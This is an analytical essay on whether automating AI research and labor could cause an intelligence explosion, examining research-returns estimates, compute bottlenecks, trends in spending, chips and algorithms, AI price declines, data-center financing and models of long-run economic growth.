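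Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through similar phases. Growth is exponential while people do the research, superexponential while automation shortens the generation time, and exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the generation time stops falling. Finally, the technology approaches a ceiling and levels off. The second exponential phase requires each generation to bring the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but does not derive. If ideas got harder to find, each generation would bring a smaller percentage gain, and growth would slow as soon as the generation time stopped falling.

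### Feedback through software alone

AI developers can avoid the wait for factories by improving software. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, who then improve the algorithms again. If this acceleration sustains itself with a fixed stock of chips, it is called a "software intelligence explosion". *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that one could happen once AI systems automate AI research, because past progress in algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

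Estimates of λ/β for software are much closer to 1 than the estimate for chips. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with those of Eth and Davidson, Ege Erdil and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*). The table also includes the estimate for chips.

| Technology | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Source |
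|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 5 | 4.6–7.3 | growth rates in Bloom and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
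| Several areas of software | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 40% less time than the one before when λ/β is 4, 4% less when it is 1.07, and 15% more when it is 0.83. Returns to research are far higher for chips than for software, but each generation of chips takes a long time. Software can complete the feedback loop in months, though its progress may not accelerate as a result.

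Tadepalli got 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency, 92 log points a year, by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, 86 log points a year. Efficiency here means how much work a given amount of computation does on tasks AI can already perform. His figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates, and published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. The staff figure covers only the hiring boom since late 2022. His calculation also assumes that staff produced all the progress, although some of it may have come from the additional computers they had for experiments.

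Tadepalli adds that capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, has to improve fast enough along with efficiency, because the slower of the two limits the overall pace. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow down everything else, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's estimate for capability uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributes a little under half of the trend to software and gets a returns ratio for capability of 3.45, well above 1. But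 the test tasks may not resemble AI research closely, and the formula assumes that the 60% stays the same however long the remaining tasks are.

He then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

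### The dispute over compute for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. If machine researchers multiply while the number of chips stays fixed, they may have to wait for computing power. Tadepalli leaves this problem out of his model, so his 49% applies only if experiments never limit the pace of research.

Experiments need compute, and training a new model from scratch takes months, but Eth and Davidson believe that developers could find ways around both constraints. In a summary of their paper, they argue that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so the same chips could complete them faster and faster. Ord accepts that shorter training times could drive an acceleration for a while, but expects them to reach a minimum.

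*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers can replace compute, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs uses σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, a growing research staff can make up for fixed compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. But if σ is below 1, fixed compute limits total research effort, however many researchers there are.

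In the notation used here, their conditions for an explosion with fixed compute are:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ/β above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | λ/β above 1 divided by labor's weight in research |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 |

A β below 0 would mean that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

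The middle row is already a problem for software. If labor's weight is 0.7, as in the formula from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, λ/β has to exceed 1.4. Among the central estimates for software in the earlier table, only the one for language models does. A moderate shortage of compute can stop a loop this close to the threshold, whereas the ratio for chips is well above it.

Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple model therefore gives σ = 2.58, which favors an explosion. But the largest AI models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive despite cheaper compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value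 is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they assume different things about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson's answer works if experiments of a fixed size are enough, because better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. But if experiments have to keep pace with the best current models, better algorithms also raise the standard a frontier experiment has to meet. The two effects cancel, so a company can run no more experiments than before, and the answer fails. Running experiments at a thousandth of full size would allow a thousand times as many, but it would not change the condition for an explosion unless machine researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

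The evidence is too weak to choose between these assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so we can learn little from their data about how companies respond when that number changes. They acknowledge that their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data but ignores the growth of models. Giving some research teams much more compute than others and comparing their progress would test the bottleneck more directly.

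### Physical limits

Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. An inward explosion stops at the best computer that physics allows, and an outward one stops when the accessible matter runs out.

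Expansion through space cannot sustain even exponential growth, because nothing travels faster than light. After t years, a civilization spreading in all directions at a fixed speed fills a volume proportional to t³, as Ord notes of growth beyond the solar system. The volume's annual growth rate is therefore 3/t, which falls to 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium.

Computers are still so far from their physical limits that Hutter would regard turning the whole planet into the best possible computer as a reasonable approximation to a singularity. But fast growth could reach even a distant limit soon. A limit a trillion times above the present level is 40 doublings away, which would take 80 years at the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years, but just over three years with a doubling every month.

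Growth may hit a ceiling below the ultimate limits of hardware and algorithms. Ord suggests that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require. Under the power law x^(−β), each doubling is harder than the last by the same factor but never impossible, so we could not work out where growth stops even if we measured λ/β precisely.

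## Spending and better algorithms as growth terms

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in AI training. Since 2020 the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year. Companies made up most of the difference by spending more on each model. Researchers also found algorithms that achieve more with each FLOP. Growth can therefore speed up without cheaper chips or AI systems that do research, at least until the budgets become too large for the economy to support.

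### Three factors that multiply

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles even though the chips do no more work. For a single training run:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

The yearly growth factors of the three terms also multiply, so their doublings per year add, like the causes in Moore's 1975 breakdown. The spending and chip figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of estimates updated on 5 November 2026. The algorithm figure is a central estimate from 2024.

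| Growth term | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per training run | 3.5 | 1.81 | 47% |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.7 | 1.43 | 38% |
| Effective compute | 14 | 3.82 | 100% |

Better chips contribute the least to growth in effective compute and would double it only every 21 months on their own. Adding better algorithms shortens the doubling time to six months, and adding larger budgets shortens it to 3.1 months. Effective compute would still have grown more than ninefold a year if chips had not improved at all.

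The total is only approximate because the three estimates cover different periods. The first two can be checked by multiplying them, and the result (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2) is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute itself.

### Larger training runs

Training compute for notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to increased spending. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The total increase over that period is roughly 10,000-fold, and larger budgets account for about three quarters of the doublings.

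The money buys more chips and more time on them. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. On that trend the largest runs would last a year by around 2029, though the date could fall between 2026 and 2036. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not add chips any faster, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold.

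Much less is known about the newest models, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used for training. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If the trend has held since then, extrapolating from Grok 4 puts the largest runs of late 2026 at roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about fourfold growth a year. This suggests that the company could have kept close to the trend, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI also uses those chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the size of any one training run can't be inferred from the total.

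OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry partly because they started with a small share of it. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry.

### Investment in data centers

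In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies had spent over $515 billion since January and planned to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. These sums include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Epoch AI expected investment in AI alone, across all companies, to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

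The multiplication from the worked example also fits the whole industry. Capital spending by the big cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5, the factor by which the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown each year since 2024.

The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of current earnings. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, shows that the four firms' investment rose by 93% to $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while cash from their operations rose by only 24% to $498 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) adds that all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

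Investors were still willing to lend. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. But if lenders and shareholders stopped funding the investment that operating cash doesn't cover, investment could grow only about as fast as that cash, and the spending term would shrink long before AI took up a large part of the world economy.

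### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much less computation a newer method needs for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024) does this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The paper modifies the formula so that each parameter and each piece of data can count for more over time. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates of "effective parameters" and "effective data" add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

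In the paper's preferred model, better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which is the 2.7-fold yearly gain in the worked example. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. That uncertainty alone means effective compute could be growing anywhere from 9-fold to 33-fold a year.

Other methods give broadly similar rates. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds a doubling about every nine months, with an even wider interval of 3.6 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many AI tests into a single scale and uses it to estimate efficiency gains. Its estimates are higher than earlier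 ones but broadly consistent with them.

All these methods have trouble separating better algorithms from larger training runs. Some algorithms save a larger share of the computation in larger runs. One might save half the computation in a small experiment and nine tenths in a frontier model, for example, so its measured benefit would rise as budgets grew even if nobody improved it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress may have arisen this way, since the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If so, the algorithm term partly depends on the other two and would shrink when spending slowed.

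### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper so fast

The price of reaching a given score on an AI test also has three factors:

price = computation needed × price of computation × seller's markup

The price of a given level of AI performance depends on the amount of computation required, the price of a FLOP and the seller's markup. A newer, smaller model may perform as well as a two-year-old one with far less computation, and competition can reduce the markup at the same time.

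Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in prices they had found. To remove the effect of changing markups, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, falling markups and other causes account for the remaining factor of 1.1 to 2.6.

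Shrinking markups can make the price of a fixed capability fall much faster for a few years than the underlying technology improves, but a markup can shrink only until the seller no longer covers its costs. Forecasters who extend such a fall for decades therefore treat a temporary gain as permanent.

Buyers' bills have not fallen as fast as prices, because buyers keep moving to harder tasks and better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whole benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attributes the rising cost per task to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that current models cost roughly 3% as much as humans on the longest tasks the models complete half the time, and that this percentage has not risen as models have improved.

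### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of how fast the price falls range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. Most of the high estimates come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks. The price per token, the unit of text that models read and write, fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the score, with a median of 50. For data after January 2024, the median was 200.

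Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their much lower rate of price decline. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens used, which matters for reasoning models because these write out long intermediate steps. They included many more models per benchmark. Their data also begin in April 2024, so they may have missed steep price falls when the market was new. This last explanation fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell fastest after January 2024. The token count also explains little for ordinary models. In the six cases where Epoch AI compared the two measures, the largest difference was between 200-fold and 400-fold a year, but Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models, for which the count matters most.

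How fast prices fall also depends on the score chosen. On a test of advanced science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and only 1.7-fold at the lowest. Cheaper rivals have more room to lower the price of a level that only one expensive model has just reached than of one that many small models passed long ago.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how list prices changed across the whole market for models of equal capability, rather than following only the cheapest model. Suppose every model on sale costs $10 and a new one matches the best of them for $1. The lowest price of that capability has fallen tenfold, but the average has fallen much less because the other models still cost $10. From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In the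 first seven months of 2026, it did not fall.

Averaging over the market cannot be the whole explanation. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, their price still fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. The period and the choice of level must also matter. The quality of the tests matters too, since developers may have trained models on the questions. When Zhu dropped six suspect benchmarks, one version of the index fell by 32% a year instead of 59%.

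In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports that token prices fall similarly slowly within market tiers, halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | cheapest token price at a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | cost of completing tasks | 13-fold |
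| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Du | token prices within market tiers | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | list prices per token at equal capability | 1.7-fold |

Epoch AI's newer figure is close to that of Gundlach and colleagues, so it is reasonable to estimate that prices fall around tenfold a year for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's data neither confirm nor refute this, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, and Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen.

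### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending that grows at a constant rate raises the growth rate of effective compute once but does not keep raising it, so even a doubling every 3.1 months does not lead to a singularity.

A rise in the growth rate can also be brief, as it was after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies rushed to buy AI chips, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. The rush permanently raised the amount of computing power but only temporarily raised its growth rate.

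Spending is also limited, because AI investment cannot exceed the output of the whole economy. The table assumes that AI investment starts at 1% of world output and that world output grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Yearly growth of AI investment | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 70% (recent pace of the cloud companies) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
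| 250% (pace of training budgets) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

If AI investment kept growing at the cloud companies' recent pace, it would reach a tenth of world output in about 2031. The starting level makes little difference, since halving it would delay each date in that row by only 1.4 years.

Training budgets can grow faster than total investment only briefly, while they are a small part of it. A $1 billion training budget would reach nearly $1 trillion after five and a half years of 3.5-fold yearly growth. Similarly, according to Epoch AI, once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold yearly growth would require total investment to more than double every year. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $50 trillion in 2031, nearly half of today's world output.

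When budgets stop outgrowing the economy, effective compute keeps growing, but more slowly. If budgets rise by only 3% a year after inflation while chips and algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows about fourfold a year instead of 14-fold. If algorithmic gains depend entirely on growth in physical compute, they shrink too, and effective compute only doubles each year. The slowdown might also be gradual, because chips last for several years and even flat investment would keep adding to the stock for a time.

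### When AI revenue pays for more compute

So far spending has been an outside input, but the models also earn money that can pay for their successors. Suppose that a company spends a fixed share of each year's revenue on compute for the next year, and that 1% more effective compute brings in ε% more revenue. Let g be the number of times a year that better chips and algorithms double the effective compute a dollar buys. If ε is below 1, growth settles at

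g / (1 − ε) doublings of effective compute per year

In the worked example, g is about 2. Effective compute would double four times a year if ε were 0.5, and ten times a year if ε were 0.8. This feedback can multiply the growth rate, but growth remains exponential.

If ε is exactly 1, the number of doublings per year rises by g every year, so growth is superexponential but finite at every date. If ε is above 1, growth speeds up even more. Ord's result about generation times implies that a singularity would still require the time between investment and revenue to shrink toward zero. A large data center takes about two years to build.

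Anthropic's accounts show that this loop can produce rapid growth that soon slows. Over the first three quarters of 2026, the company's revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, so quarterly growth fell from about 145% to 47%. Over the nine months, revenue was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were 4.3 times as high, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. These figures are not enough to estimate ε, because serving more customers also requires more compute.

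In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's level. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such sums, which is possible if growth continues but difficult if demand is close to saturation.

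Outside investors can fund the loop in the meantime. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees. But investors expect a return, and AI revenue has to come from customers' incomes. As that revenue becomes a noticeable share of world output, ε must fall, unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

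## Machine workers and the growth of the whole economy

Spending on AI can keep growing faster than the world economy for only a few more years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Economic growth has accelerated before. World population took thousands of years to double in prehistory, whereas world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. The main argument for another acceleration is that machines would restart the process behind the earlier one, in which more people came up with more ideas, and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. The main argument against it is that cheap machines add little to total output as long as people still have to do some of the essential work.

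### More people, more ideas

Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their 1960 hyperbola to population figures for the years 1 to 1958. With rounded numbers, it is

population = 200 billion / (2026 − year)

This gives 3 billion people for 1960, which is correct, and 7.7 billion for 2000, when the true number was 6.1 billion. The growth rate on the curve is 1/(2026 − year), so it rises from 0.05% a year in the year 1 to 1.5% in 1960. The growth exponent p is 2.

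In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for such growth. He assumed that every person has the same small chance of finding a useful idea, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. He also assumed that people have more children whenever they can feed them, so population rises in proportion to technology. Under these assumptions, population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, which is the equation with p = 2.

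In his comment on the CITP post, Christiano used this history to answer Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. He wrote that population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. At those rates, population doubles in about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. He granted that output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950 and that growth rates cannot rise forever. He considered it an open question whether technology leaves room for growth of 10% or even 100% a year. He thought most people would call a very large rise in growth rates a singularity, even if nothing became infinite. The history does refute Felten's claim, but it doesn't establish that the cause of the old acceleration still operates.

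A good fit can't identify that cause either. Bellina and colleagues get the same hyperbola by assuming that population grows in proportion to the number of possible pairs of people, which is close to half the square of the population. If pairing explains the curve, the curve has no bearing on machines. Only Kremer's explanation extends to machines, because they might find ideas too.

### Steps instead of a curve

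In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. He fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The first is a sum of four exponentials. The second, which he prefers, has three and lets an old and a new mode of growth support each other, so the change between them can be gradual.

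| Growth mode | Doubling time, four added exponentials | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The sum of exponentials fits the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, though the sum has more adjustable parameters. That hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004.

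In the preferred model, each new mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the last. If another mode followed with a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it is based on three earlier jumps, one of which is the step from the growth of animal brains to human hunters. The model that adds exponentials gives next doubling times from 18 days to four years. To estimate when the next mode would start, Hanson asked when industry would have multiplied output as much as earlier modes did. The preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

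The preferred model has also overestimated recent growth. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the farming and industrial rates. At that rate, output would double about every 12.5 years, but it actually took 19.

Hanson's account of how a new mode begins is more useful than his dates. A fast-growing activity starts as too small a part of the economy to visibly affect the total. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Nearly all such activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy enough that everything else speeds up to match it. AI computing is now growing fast enough to be a candidate, but many booms that later faded also grew fast enough.

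### Roodman's fit

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a smooth accelerating curve and added random shocks that push output off its path, like plagues and wars in real history. In his model, the growth rate can rise with output. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Output exploded thousands of years ago in some of them, but in others it still had not exploded by the year 5000.

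Nearly all of Roodman's simulations that start from actual 2019 output reach infinity, though he had hoped that randomness would make this possible but not inevitable. The median year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for random events and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not for the chance that the model itself is wrong.

To test the model, he fitted it to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model allows. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. The simple hyperbola he drew through the same data implies growth of about 8% a year in 2026, whereas the world economy grows by around 3%.

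Roodman (2026) argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In an equation where output alone sets its own growth, a constant rate requires p to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. But *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by one of his colleagues, points out that models in which ideas get harder to find produce steady growth without any such coincidence whenever the population grows exponentially. These models would also predict the lack of acceleration since 1880.

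### How far to trust the ancient figures

These long series share much of their data, and the early figures are partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates most authors use, wrote that they had pulled numbers out of the sky, but "not often." For dates before 10,000 BC, the output series that Hanson started from relied on a single source from 1960. He replaced that source with two population estimates, of about ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

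The output figures for years before 1800 add little independent evidence. Roodman's first value, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. If an ancient society became richer without growing in population, the change would not show up in such a series.

Large errors in the early population estimates would not remove the overall acceleration. Growth from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to about 200 million in the year 1 averages 0.04% a year. If the starting figure were three times too high or too low, the average would be 0.05% or 0.03%, far below the 2.1% of 1968. But the figures are too rough to show whether growth accelerated smoothly, along a hyperbola, or in a few steps, and the two patterns lead to very different forecasts.

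### Falling birth rates

Kremer's loop depends on people turning higher output into more children. They did so for most of history but stopped above a certain income, and population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. Continuing the old curve to 2047 ignores this change. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* says that any model of early growth would naturally fail this way, and notes that Kremer adjusted his own model to allow for it.

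Steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. When population growth no longer supplies them, countries can train a larger share of their people as researchers for a while, but a shrinking population would eventually slow progress.

Machines could restore the feedback between output and ideas. An economy that produced more could build more machine workers, and some of those could look for ideas. The long history is evidence about what happens when more output creates more minds, so a forecast based on it depends on machines that can replace people in nearly all work, including building more machines. Without them, even a model that fit the last 12,000 years perfectly would be little help in predicting the next 50.

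### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what such machines would do to growth even if they never discovered anything. He started from a standard production formula:

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

Y is output, A is general technology, L is labor, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and education, and M is ordinary computers. The exponents, which are the weights of each input, add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

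At first, machines intelligent enough to do a person's job cost more than the person, so nobody builds them. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, so wages rise along with output per person. Computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a machine worker costs less than a human one. From then on, the labor input L is the number of people plus the number of machines, and investors add machines as long as these earn back their cost.

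Under steady growth, the growth rate of output is

(growth of A + weight of human labor × population growth + weight of computers × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − weight of capital − weight of computers)

The denominator reflects reinvestment. Extra output pays for more capital and computers, which raise output again, and the gain is larger when investment can buy more of the inputs. Hanson assumed that technology grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of 34.7 log points a year:

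- Before machine workers: (1.0 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 log points a year
- With machine workers: (1.0 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 log points a year

Growth becomes about ten times as fast for two reasons. Labor's weight of 0.25 moves to an input whose price is falling quickly, which multiplies the numerator by five. And because investment can now buy labor, the denominator halves.

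The first three rows below are Hanson's cases. The others put different prices into his formula.

| Case | Growth, log points a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3 | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45 | 18 months |
| People keep a fifth of labor's weight | 31 | 27 months |
| Every job, prices fall as for AI chips in 2023–2025 | 51 | 16 months |
| Every job, but machine workers get only 5 log points a year cheaper | 13 | 5.4 years |
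| Every job, and computers stop getting cheaper | 4.3 | 16 years |

The last two rows matter most for physical work. A robot also needs motors, metal and a building to work in, and their prices have not halved every two years. If the price of a machine worker fell slowly, growth would rise to about three times its old rate, and if computers stopped getting cheaper, it would return to its old rate. The large acceleration in this model comes from extending Moore's-law-type progress to a quarter of the economy's inputs.

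The number of machine workers grows faster than computer prices fall. Investors keep adding machines until a worker earns no more than a machine costs, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices, a fall of about 35 log points a year. Total output grows by 45 log points a year. The workforce therefore grows by the sum of the two rates, 80 log points a year, and doubles about every ten months. Human wages could fall below subsistence, although people who own a steady share of capital would become much richer. Wages could still rise with output if customers kept paying humans for certain services, as in the third row.

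The model also generously assumes that machines appear as soon as somebody pays for them and that nothing wears out. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the weights. Raising all of them by a fifth, while adjusting technology to keep the old growth rate, brings the doubling time with machine workers below six months.

Hanson also tried a version in which production experience improves technology and makes computers cheaper. In that version, moving only 4% of labor's weight to machines ends steady growth, and output accelerates without limit. Computers have probably taken over more work than that since he wrote, but output has not accelerated this way, so his parameters for this version are presumably wrong.

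A less fragile version adds research to an economy in which machines have replaced all labor and no fixed input, such as land, limits production. Output is then technology multiplied by the stock of machines and other capital. If machines also do the research in Jones's equation, the growth exponent p of that stock approaches 1 + λ/(1+β). With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, the estimate for the US economy, p is about 1.2. In this model, a singularity would therefore be delayed but not prevented if ideas were very hard to find, because the machines multiply even when research makes little progress.

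### Work that machines cannot do

In the table's third case, people keep some jobs and growth falls from 45 to 31 log points. The effect is mild, and its size depends on how easily cheap work can replace expensive work. In Hanson's formula, human jobs receive the same share of income however much the machines produce. Aghion and colleagues start instead from what the economist William Baumol called "cost disease", in which industries with little productivity growth, such as live music, take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what the economy does best.

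A numerical example makes the difference clear. Suppose that machines already do 90% of all tasks, that a fixed number of people do the other 10%, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so cheap tasks replace expensive ones poorly. Let m be the output of the machine tasks compared with the start. Total output is then

1 / (0.9/m + 0.1)

If m doubles every two years, the economy develops like this:

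| Year | Machine tasks, m | Total output | Growth, log points a year | Human tasks' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 31 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 28 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 24 | 31% |
| 10 | 32 | 7.8 | 8 | 78% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 99% |

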